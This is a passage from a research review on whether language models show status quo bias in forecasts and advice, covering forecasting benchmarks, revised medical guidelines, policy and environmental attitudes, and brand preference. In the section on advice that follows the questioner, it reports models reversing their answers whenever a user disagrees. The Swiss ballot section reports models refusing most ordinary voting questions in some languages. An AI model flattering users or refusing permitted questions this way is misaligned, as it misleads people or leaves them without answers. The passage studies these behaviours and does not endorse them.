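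Models' forecasts leaned too far toward "yes" in at least one set of questions checked against real outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their forecasts were 7 to 14 points too high on average. On technology questions, they were 25 points too high, and so were human forecasts made before the release of ChatGPT. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

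If so, the models learned more from hype about technology than from its failures, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But the evidence is thin. The comparison with people covers only five subject categories, with 24 questions on technology, and its correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hedging toward 50% could also explain the lean if most of the questions resolved "no."

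Forecasts of scientific advances can also be checked for timing. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that six models predicted advances later than they happened, by an average of about 5 months for Llama 3.3 and 36 months for GPT-4o. These errors may not reflect pessimism about new things, because the date questions covered only advances that had already been published. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to predict dates that were too late for such a list, because the list leaves out advances that took longer than expected or never came.

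Larger benchmarks don't necessarily show whether models err toward "yes" or "no." *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the more recent half, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. The models' forecasts were therefore informative, but Brier scores don't measure the direction of the remaining errors.

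Those models were given only the question, while stronger systems also search for evidence and combine several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Results from an older model working from memory may therefore be a poor guide to the best systems available now.

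### Do they lean toward "no change"?

The most direct recent evidence comes from *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026), which gave 13 models survey information about real American households and asked them to predict what those households did next. In one task, the models predicted whether unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later. Only half of the workers were, but three leading models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) predicted continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of them. In five of the nine tasks with categorical answers, GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every household.

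This apparently strong status quo bias may come from asking for a single answer. Suppose each worker has a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding a job and a 20% chance of leaving the labor force. The best single guess for every worker is "still unemployed," even though it will be wrong half the time. Asking for probabilities would show whether the models assign a low probability to change for almost every worker.

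Other results in the same study are the opposite of what a simple bias toward "no change" would produce. When people reported their own probabilities for events such as losing a job, about 27% of their answers exactly repeated those from the previous survey, and the models expected too much change. The models also overestimated how strongly households respond to new circumstances. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of the extra money from a permanent 10% rise in income, while the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

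An AI's preference for the status quo can also come from its instructions. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, describe a standard prompt for forecasting bots that includes a request for the outcome if nothing changed and the statement that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome." Bots using this prompt finished in the top ten in three tournaments, so the advice is not obviously bad for forecasting.

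Metaculus gives an example where such caution led to a better forecast. Professional forecasters put the chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl at 78%, the bots put it at 20%, and Musk did not attend. Metaculus chose this example as one of the bots' biggest wins, so it isn't evidence of how often the status quo is the right forecast. The example does mean that a tester should check the prompt before attributing a model's lean toward "no change" to its training data.

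### No scored forecasts for energy or infrastructure

No published study appears to have compared language models' forecasts of energy or infrastructure costs, delays or cancellations with the actual results. The accuracy of an AI advisor's forecasts when it compares a reactor with a gas plant is therefore untested. The cancer trials show that models can be too pessimistic about completion, but trials and reactors fail for different reasons and leave different records, so the finding may not apply to reactors.

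Much of the data for such a study already exists. A tester could take the projects in the cost data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues and ask a model how likely each one was to run more than 50% over budget. If the model predicted this for 80% of the nuclear projects, when the true figure was 55%, its forecasts would be too pessimistic. But a model's training data may include the outcomes of famous projects, and the cost data leave out abandoned projects.

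Projects still undecided, such as the 415 data centers in Miklian's inventory, avoid the memory problem. A researcher could record forecasts for them now, along with an exact definition of cancellation and a deadline, and score the forecasts once outcomes are known.

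## Tests with medical guidelines that have changed

Medical societies and health authorities publish clinical guidelines on how doctors should treat a condition, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Researchers use the revisions to test whether language models still give old advice. A forecast of a cancer trial can't be checked until the trial ends, but an answer about a revised guideline can be checked right away against the newest recommendation, which is the agreed reference answer. The earlier version has also been in print longer, so a model's training data may contain more text that repeats it.

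One such reversal concerns rectal cancer. In some patients, doctors can find no remaining tumor after the treatment that normally precedes surgery. A 2021 guideline from three Spanish cancer groups did not formally recommend monitoring these patients instead of operating, an approach called watch-and-wait. It limited the approach to clinical trials and individually selected patients because no randomized trial had confirmed the long-term results. Under the 2025 edition, doctors should present watch-and-wait as an option because cancer outcomes are comparable to those after surgery.

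A model that still gave the 2021 advice would steer patients toward surgery, the incumbent treatment. That would look like status quo bias, but the model might simply not have learned about the 2025 edition. (It would not look like omission bias, because surgery is the more active choice.)

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models can follow guidelines published after their release, partly because new editions often keep earlier recommendations. A fair test of status quo bias therefore has to use only the recommendations that changed.

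### Old and new verdicts from memory

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built their test from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organization that gathers the studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions. Their main dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A subset, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 on which Cochrane's verdict changed.

Eight models answered from memory with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Vladika and colleagues scored the same answers against both the old verdicts and the latest ones. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model identifies each kind of verdict without overusing any of them.

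| Model | Score on old verdicts | Score on latest verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

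The paper concludes that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but only six scored higher on the old verdicts, and Mistral's difference is negligible. A model that picked one of the three answers at random would score about 33 on either set and match the old verdict a third of the time. Most of the models did about as well as random guessing, so the table mainly shows that they could not reliably give Cochrane's verdicts, old or new.

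The full dataset gives better evidence that older knowledge is stronger. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran to 2023, so training cutoffs can't explain a decline that starts so early. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings have had more time to spread across the web. They searched OLMo 2's training data, which are public, and found that the titles of older reviews appear more often. Yet OLMo 2 is one of the two models that did better on the latest verdicts, so frequency can't fully explain the results. The questions in recent reviews may also be harder.

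A model with outdated knowledge could still look pessimistic about treatments. Among the 512 changed questions, the share of "supported" verdicts rose from 30% to 43%, while "not enough information" fell from 46% to 31%. If most of the questions ask whether a treatment helps, as the published examples do, a model that repeated the old verdicts would be too doubtful on average. Its doubt would come from the lack of trial results at the time, not from a record of failures.

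### Current guidelines and superseded ones

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, seem to have found the opposite. The rectal cancer reversal comes from the collection they turned into a test called TempoMed-Bench. Each of its 721 questions describes a clinical situation and asks what a particular society's guideline from a particular year recommends. The options are the newer edition's recommendation, the older edition's, two invented alternatives and "I do not know."

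When the question named the newer edition, GPT-5 chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, the older recommendation 15.1% and an invented alternative 2.9%. Guan and colleagues then changed the year in the question so that the older recommendation became correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because "older" means something different in each. Vladika and colleagues found a decline across questions from different years, which were usually about different topics. TempoMed's gap is between two editions of the same guideline. Suppose a model's training data include a lot of text about a 2012 guideline, less about the 2004 edition it replaced and very little about a 2025 guideline for another disease. The model will do better on the 2012 guideline than on either of the others. Among TempoMed's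 current guidelines, which date from 2008 to 2026, Guan and colleagues did find that accuracy declined gradually for more recent ones, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff.

The historical questions also test whether the model adjusts its answers to the date. A model that always gave the current recommendation would get every current question right and every historical one wrong. GPT-5 did adjust to some extent. On the 721 questions, it got 79.7% right for the newer edition and 37.7% for the older one. If it had given the same answers for both editions, it could have got at most 20.3% of the historical questions right.

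Part of the conflict remains because GPT-4o was in both studies and its results differed. On Cochrane's changed questions, its answers were slightly closer to the old verdicts, but in TempoMed it chose the current recommendation about six times as often as the old one. TempoMed's current answers may be easier to guess. For example, one question is about a radiotherapy department that wants an electronic safety checklist with automatic data entry and alerts. The current answer includes both features and the old answer includes neither, so a model could pick the right one without knowing either guideline.

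Guan and colleagues also asked whether the models agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A perfect model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for only about 4% of the guidelines tested, although this standard is demanding because it requires a consistent pattern across 54 answers. GPT-5 favored the newer recommendation in every year for 13% of the guidelines and did not consistently favor the older one for any. Its errors came more from inconsistency about when the recommendations changed than from a preference for old advice.

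### When the new evidence is in the question

A model can also have the new guidance in front of it and still fail to apply it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changed recommendations that they derived from the guideline histories behind TempoMed. They used three conditions:

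- Closed-book: the model gets only the clinical topic.
- Prior-only: the model also gets the old recommendation and its year.
- Full-evidence: the model gets the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, with an instruction to update the recommendation.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, so they show how models use new evidence, not what they remember. GPT-5 graded each answer on three points: whether it recognized the direction of the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. Five of the 14 models illustrate the range:

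| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognized many more changes than it fully incorporated. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20 percentage points, and largest for Gemma 3 12B, at 37.

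Most of that gap comes from errors other than repeating the old recommendation. In Zeng and colleagues' detailed study of Qwen3-4B's errors, the model failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers, but it wrongly kept outdated content in only 5.9% and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Even if those two groups don't overlap, at least about three-quarters of the incomplete answers had neither fault. More often, the model left out a detail or a condition, misstated the strength of the recommendation or applied it to the wrong group of patients.

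Suppose a new guideline recommends a drug for people over 65 with healthy kidneys, and the model recommends it for everyone over 65. The answer reflects the change but leaves out the requirement for healthy kidneys. This mistake could hurt someone, but it is the reverse of status quo bias because the model recommends the new treatment too widely.

Two doctors reviewed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, but 83 of those were still clinically correct and the other 61 were clinically wrong. The instructions had asked for a direct and concise recommendation, and Qwen3-4B was less likely to incorporate a revision fully when the new recommendation was long. Part of the gap may therefore come from asking for brief answers and then grading them on completeness.

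Results by type of revision give mixed evidence that Qwen3-4B favors old advice. The best evidence seems to be revisions that replaced one recommendation with another, since the model recognized 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%. However, its highest rate of full incorporation, 72.0%, was for revisions that withdrew a recommendation, which should be difficult for a model biased toward old advice. There were only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the overall differences among the 12 types of revision were not statistically significant.

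Outdated content persisted more often after some kinds of revision than others. The rate was 10.7% when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation and 3.0% when it added a new one. This is unsurprising, since an addition usually leaves no old advice to keep. The rates were close for revisions that extended a recommendation to more patients (10.6%) and revisions that restricted it to fewer (9.2%), although a general reluctance to adopt new treatments should make extensions harder to accept. These two rates represent only about 11 and 6 answers.

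Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, the share mixing old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The instruction reduced the use of old advice but did little about missing details, which were the larger problem.

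Those error rates are for a small model with its reasoning mode turned off. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol do not show how many of its incomplete answers kept old advice.

### Ways to update a model's medical knowledge

The simplest way to get current advice is to put the current guideline in the question. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines disagree. The test took place a few days after the new guideline came out, so GPT-4 could not have learned it in training. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51% from memory and 91% when the model had access to it. Five cases are very few, but the training cutoff is enough to explain the 51%.

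A larger test gave similar results. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Gemini models on 630 cases written from revisions to the medical reference work *BMJ Best Practice* between December 2025 and September 2026. Without help, the models followed the revised advice 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised text raised it by 15.0.

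Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave the models the superseded text, and every model then did worse than with no text. The models evidently followed whichever edition they were given, at least some of the time. That doesn't fit a strong bias toward old advice, but a user who pastes in an old document can get outdated advice from a model that would otherwise have given the current answer.

Search tools have the same weakness when they return several documents. In TempoMed, one set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. Guan and colleagues describe one case in which the search found the right guideline along with other documents, and the model still answered incorrectly.

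Developers can instead change the model itself. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, found current cancer recommendations that Qwen3-4B rejected and wrote training questions about them in four formats. The best format was the extended matching question, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model must learn which recommendation fits which patient. The researchers compared fine-tuning on these questions with retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, and with knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in the model.

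| Method | Accuracy on cancer staging | Score on general clinical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, three other formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, two methods | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

Knowledge editing cut the general score by more than half, so anyone who tries to remove outdated information from an AI advisor should also check its other abilities.

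The answer key also needs checking. Huang and colleagues tested the updated models on an older set of lung cancer questions, only 43.8% of which still agreed with the latest guideline. Every update method lowered the score, from 32.7% to between 20.2% and 28.7%. The drop may partly reflect successful updates, but a tester who trusted the old key would have concluded that the updates had failed.

### Outdated advice that favors a new treatment

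In the rectal cancer example, outdated knowledge and status quo bias both favor surgery. They favor different answers when the older source supported a change in practice more strongly than the newer one. In 2014, a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent a serious bowel disease in premature babies and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice." The 2023 update was less confident and called for more large, high-quality trials. When Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B whether probiotics reduce the risk, it said yes and cited the 2014 review, so its outdated answer favored changing what doctors did.

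Models can also default to familiar advice when neither recommendation is out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases on which the American and international editions of the same reference work differ. The Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions, and giving them the matching edition cut the gap to 5.4 points. The researchers suggest that the models have learned American medicine more thoroughly. If so, a recommendation can become a model's default because of the large volume of text supporting it, rather than because it is older or already in use.

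To find out whether a model prefers surgery because it is the current treatment, a tester could supply the 2025 guideline and describe the hospital's usual practice as surgery in one version and watch-and-wait in the other. If the description made no difference and the model recommended surgery only when it lacked the 2025 guideline, the problem would be outdated knowledge. None of these studies includes this comparison.

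These tests also don't show whether a record of failure influences the advice. The 2021 guideline recommended caution about watch-and-wait because the approach lacked randomized trials, not because it had a history of failure. A model that repeats that caution today could be wrong even if its training data contained no accounts of watch-and-wait going badly.

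## What AI systems recommend when asked open questions

A tester can check an AI's answer about rectal cancer against the latest guideline. People also ask AI advisors how a country should cut its emissions or whether a county should welcome a data center, and these questions have no published correct answers. Researchers have recorded how models answer such questions and looked for a pattern. Most of this work measures recommendations and opinions, not the forecasts behind them.

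### Small remedies for environmental problems

Hamish van der Ven, who studies business and sustainability at the University of British Columbia, makes the most direct claim that chatbots favor the status quo. In a 2025 paper in *Environmental Research Letters*, he and several students asked four chatbots the same questions about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. Van der Ven describes the results in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* The chatbots mostly proposed mild changes, such as wider use of sustainable technology and more public education. They avoided proposals to rethink economic growth or dismantle colonialism, and nearly all their answers omitted the term "environmental justice". They also blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial firms. Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions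 tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* adds that the answers largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. Newer versions of the chatbots were no better, according to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*.

Showing that the chatbots' advice is incremental doesn't show that it is wrong. Van der Ven argues that small steps are far too slow to avert environmental crises. Someone who expects carbon prices and cheap solar panels to solve most of the problem would find the same advice sensible, and would consider it a mistake to call for an end to economic growth.

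One criticism is easier to test than the others. Van der Ven was surprised that chatbots so often recommend public awareness, "despite the overwhelming evidence suggesting that public awareness doesn't work." If the evidence is that one-sided, the advice is bad regardless of one's politics, but it would be a mistake about what works, which is different from a preference for the status quo.

The study also uses "status quo" to mean the economic and political order, while a utility would use it to mean the power plants it has now. A chatbot that recommends more wind and solar power is advising utilities to replace much of what they now run, even if van der Ven considers that answer timid.

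Comparing the chatbots' answers with people's would also help. If environmental scientists also put technology and education first when they answered the same questions at the same length, the chatbots' answers would reflect a common view. That view might still be wrong, but the bias would not be specific to AI.

### Greener than the average German

Models seem to favor the existing order less when they respond to statements someone else wrote. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 statements from a German government survey that 2,552 people answered in 2024. The statements included the claims that the industrialized world reached the natural limits to growth long ago and that environmental problems can be solved only by fundamentally reorganizing the economy and people's way of life.

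The answers produce two scores, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for beliefs about it. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both, and four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average.

This does not contradict van der Ven's results, because a model can agree with a radical idea that it would never bring up. An open question tests what the model mentions, and a survey statement tests what it accepts. (The scores also combine many statements, so a high one doesn't prove that a model agreed with the two about growth and the economy.)

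Kunkel and colleagues also asked about household choices such as heat pumps, electric cars and flights. They estimate that following a model's recommendations would save between less than 1 and about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Most of these recommendations go against the incumbent option, such as a gas boiler or a gasoline car. However, the questions did not include prices. Agreeing was also the green answer for all nine statements about specific habits, so a model that tends to agree would appear to favor new technology.

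The models' answers were less green on carbon prices. Asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. This difference could matter a lot in advice about power plants. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so using a carbon price of 100 euros instead of 300 lowers the estimated cost of its electricity by 80 euros per megawatt-hour. An advisor could express strong concern about the climate and still favor the gas plant because it assumed a low carbon price.

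The low prices may reflect a market price rather than a bias, though. Eleven models answered with 100 euros or less, close to the average of about 73 euros that European emission permits fetched at auction in 2025. Kunkel and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the models' valuations, because some changed by orders of magnitude when a question mentioned trillions instead of billions.

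### Politics or the failure record?

None of those results show how models judge nuclear power against wind and solar, but Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Large Means Left*. They gave seven open models the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide for German voters. The statements include proposals to return to nuclear power, keep subsidizing renewable energy and give rail priority over roads.

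On average, the models' agreement scores were between 65% and 68% with the Left party, the Greens and the Social Democrats. Their scores were 43% to 47% with the center-right CDU/CSU and 36% to 39% with the far-right AfD. Each score combines all 38 statements, most of which have nothing to do with energy, so it doesn't measure a model's position on reactors.

The scores suggest another explanation for any AI advice against building reactors. Germany's left-leaning parties have long opposed nuclear power and supported wind and solar. A model with similar leanings might advise against a new reactor even if its training data contained no accounts of delayed or canceled ones.

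Unfortunately, politics and the failure record predict nearly the same advice. The cost overruns below are the averages from Flyvbjerg and colleagues:

| New plant | Mean cost overrun | Advice based on the cost record | Advice based on German left-leaning politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1% | Favorable | Favorable |
| Wind | 12% | Favorable | Favorable |
| Fossil fuel | 18% | Fairly favorable | Unfavorable |
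| Nuclear | 120% | Unfavorable | Unfavorable |

Only advice on the fossil-fuel plant can distinguish the two explanations. A model that opposed new reactors because of their overruns should mostly accept a new gas plant, while a model that followed the German left should oppose both. A third explanation, status quo bias, predicts that the advice will depend on what the utility already runs. No study appears to have compared models' positions on these technologies with both politics and the cost record.

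The political lean also varies between models. Exler and colleagues found that it was stronger in larger models, but they tested only seven. One of the seven, Mistral 7B, answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, so its scores mostly reflect hedging. Kunkel and colleagues tested 31 models and found no significant relationship between model size and environmental attitudes.

### From a questionnaire to a ballot

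The leaning a model shows on a questionnaire may not predict what it recommends on an actual proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year. First, 66 models answered the questions in Smartvote, a Swiss voter guide. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost all of them in German, leaving eight models.

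On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. But they agreed more with Die Mitte on the real proposals, by 22 points.

Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but reject more proposals once the trade-offs become concrete. That would be a kind of status quo bias, since a "no" vote keeps the current law. Two models fit this explanation well. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral rejected 40, and neither treated progressive and conservative proposals very differently. The study's scores imply that Swiss voters rejected only 26.

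| Model | Share of "yes" votes in German | Share of "yes" votes in Italian | Same answer in all four national languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 51% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 56% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 40% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 94% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 10% | 83% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 38% | 50% |

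The other six models approved about as many proposals as the voters did, or more, so not all the models are averse to change. Even the evidence on Grok and Mistral has the same weakness as the OMIT benchmark, because keeping the current law always means answering "no."

The language differences are also evidence against a settled preference for current law. Mistral approved more than twice as many proposals in Italian as in German. In Romansh, the smallest national language, it refused to answer on 42% of the proposals and approved 82% of the rest. Grok's approval rate rose from 6% to 25% when it had the full official booklet, with arguments for and against, although it answered only 36 of the questions in that form.

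Another problem is that the models may be reproducing results from their training data, which could include news coverage of most of these votes. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority for votes held after a model's release, but two of the models had only eight such votes each.

Barmettler also argues that memorization could not explain the shift toward the center, because a memorized result doesn't determine which party a model's answers match. This argument holds only if all parties win about equally often. Centrist parties are often part of the majority, so a model that simply reproduced memorized results could look centrist.

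The contrast between principles and practice may also be overstated. Smartvote includes specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the models received arguments for and against each one.

### Advice that follows the questioner

A model's recommendation can also depend on what the user seems to believe. In *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, Hirose and Uchida (2025) put 436 questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, asking each question ten times. They then repeated every question with an added sentence in which the user expressed the opposite view to the model's.

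Asked in English whether it is realistic to use only reusable packaging materials, GPT-4o mini answered yes all ten times and Gemini answered no all ten times. When the user disagreed, both models reversed their answers in every trial. Across all the questions, GPT-4o mini changed its answers much more readily than Gemini.

Newer models also adapt to the user. Kunkel and colleagues described the user as, for example, the chief financial officer of a large corporation or an employee of a campaign group. On average, this moved the environmental scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.9 points, Grok 4.1 by 1.6 and GPT-5.2 by 0.7. These shifts are substantial because the scores of all 31 models lie between about 6 and 10 on a ten-point scale.

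An AI advisor's tendency to please its users could look just like status quo bias. The people who ask whether to replace a gas plant often work for the company that owns it, so the advisor may recommend keeping it. The same advisor might recommend a reactor to a reactor developer. Swapping which plant is described as the current one would not separate the two explanations if the swap also changed what the user seemed to want.

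### Simulated neighbors of a data center

Planners can also use a model to predict how the public will react. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) simulated 1,000 residents for each of two American counties, with ages, incomes, jobs and other characteristics that matched census figures. GPT-5 then answered 13 questions about a proposed 100-megawatt data center on behalf of each resident.

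Wu and colleagues set the results beside a national poll of real voters by Heatmap News:

| Respondents | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated residents, Taylor County, Texas | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| Simulated residents, Loudoun County, Virginia | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Real voters, nationwide | 44% | 42% | 14% |

In these figures, the simulated residents are far less hostile than real voters. If the models had learned from an exaggerated record of protest, the simulated residents should be more hostile than real voters. But only the simulated residents could choose "neutral", which is one reason Wu and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly.

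Among respondents who took a side, 5% were opposed in Taylor County, 61% in Loudoun County and 49% in the national poll. So the simulation might understate opposition in Taylor and overstate it in Loudoun. It might also be right about both, since Loudoun has the world's largest concentration of data centers and its residents know the drawbacks. Only a poll of real people in each county could show whether the simulation is accurate.

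Still, 2% opposition is hard to believe after the local votes against data centers in November 2026. Those votes took place where the issue was contentious enough to reach a ballot, but a planner who relied on the simulation could badly underestimate opposition. That mistake would favor the new project by making it look easier to build than it is.

Some answers depended more on the choice of model than on anything about the county. In Taylor County, 20% of the residents simulated by GPT-5 expected the data center to have a positive economic effect, compared with 91% of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen-Max. About 40% of GPT-5's residents did not trust the government to regulate it, compared with almost none of Qwen-Max's. The answers of a thousand simulated people therefore can't be treated as a thousand independent opinions. The answers were also very uniform, with 97% of GPT-5's residents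 worried about the environment.

Wu and colleagues propose a correction based on a small survey of real people. Researchers would measure how far the simulated answers usually differ from the real ones, then use that difference to set a margin of error for new simulations. The simulations cost about $36, but Wu and colleagues did not carry out this extra step because of its cost.

### Brands as a cleaner comparison

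Shopping advice is easier to study because an experimenter can make two products identical except for their names, as Chu and Hou did with skincare. They found a weak preference for a real brand, and the same preference appeared with USB cables and batteries, whose quality is easier to compare.

Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82% of the variation in the models' rankings, while position in the list explained 6.5% and the brand name only 1.2%. These shares depend on the products in the test, which ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. The brand would have mattered much more if every product had been of middling quality. Among middling products, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the invented ones.

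The models may have been avoiding unknown names rather than favoring famous ones. Chu and Hou think this is unlikely, because a small advantage overcame the preference and because Anker cables were harder to beat than Duracell batteries. Their first reason is weak, since a mild distrust of unknown names would also be easy to overcome. The distinction matters for energy advice because a new reactor design might have both an unfamiliar name and no operating history.

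In another of their experiments, the models' recommendations of the real brand fell from 100% to about 20% when one invented brand claimed clinical evidence, but recovered to 94% when all nine invented brands did. If all the companies developing new reactors describe their designs as proven and affordable, an AI advisor might similarly give those claims less weight and go back to recommending the familiar option, though nobody has tested this with reactors.

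In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open questions instead of a fixed list. They told six models that they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise, and asked for up to five brands. They asked each model about each product 40 times, which produced 1,200 lists.

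Well-known brands did not generally dominate the recommendations. The models never recommended Black+Decker or Craftsman drills, L.L.Bean jackets or Philips coffee makers. They rarely recommended Disney Cruise Line but often recommended Viking, which consumers know less well. Malthouse and colleagues conclude that the models show little evidence of the popularity bias found in older recommendation systems.

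That conclusion depends on what counts as popularity. The study's main measure was salience, a survey-based score for how readily a brand comes to mind. But the best predictor of a brand's prominence in the lists was how often people searched for it on Google, which is also a kind of popularity. The result is compatible with Chu and Hou's, because a model can favor any known brand over an invented one without favoring the most famous brands.

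The models had information about the brands they left out. When shoppers described their needs, such as a drill for weekend projects, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the question used language from the brands' own marketing, those figures rose to 81% and 89%. This is good evidence that the answer to an open question can omit options that a model would recommend under other wording. A chatbot that leaves nuclear power or limits to growth out of a general answer about climate change may still recommend them when asked a more specific question.

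### Why the same advice can have different causes

Malthouse and colleagues do not claim that Google searches cause recommendations. A good drill could attract both searches and favorable reviews, and the model might have learned from the reviews. Chu and Hou could attribute their result to the brand name because the products were otherwise identical.

Most studies of energy and policy advice provide weaker evidence of bias because they don't establish which choice was better. If an AI advisor recommends extending the old gas plant in 80 out of 100 real cases, a tester can't call that a bias without knowing in how many of the 100 extension was the better choice.

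Even if an AI system is shown to favor the incumbent, the cause could be that it overestimates reactor costs, assumes too low a carbon price, or tends to tell the utility's staff what they want to hear.

Often nobody knows the right number, so the best available comparison is with other advisors. If engineers with the same information recommended extension in 55 cases, the AI would differ from them by 25 points, but the engineers could be the ones who are wrong.

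Neither comparison would show whether the failure record was responsible. To test that, a researcher would have to change only the accounts of failed projects that the model learns from, much as Chu and Hou changed only the name on the jar.

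## Where in training such a bias arises

The claim that a model inherits a bias from the failure record is causal. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model on text that is identical except for the rate of reactor failures it reports, which is accurate for one copy and exaggerated fivefold for the other. If the second copy gave lower forecasts for new reactors, the exaggerated record would be the cause. If it also recommended the gas plant more often, the record would have changed its advice too.

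The developer would need to train several models of each kind, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents. Two models trained on identical text can end up with different biases if they use different random seeds, the numbers that set these chance details. A gap between just one model of each kind could therefore be due to chance.

No published experiment appears to have done this with accounts of failed projects. Researchers have instead studied which stage of training produces biases in general, and how much added documents can change a model's beliefs and behavior.

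### Swapping the fine-tuning data

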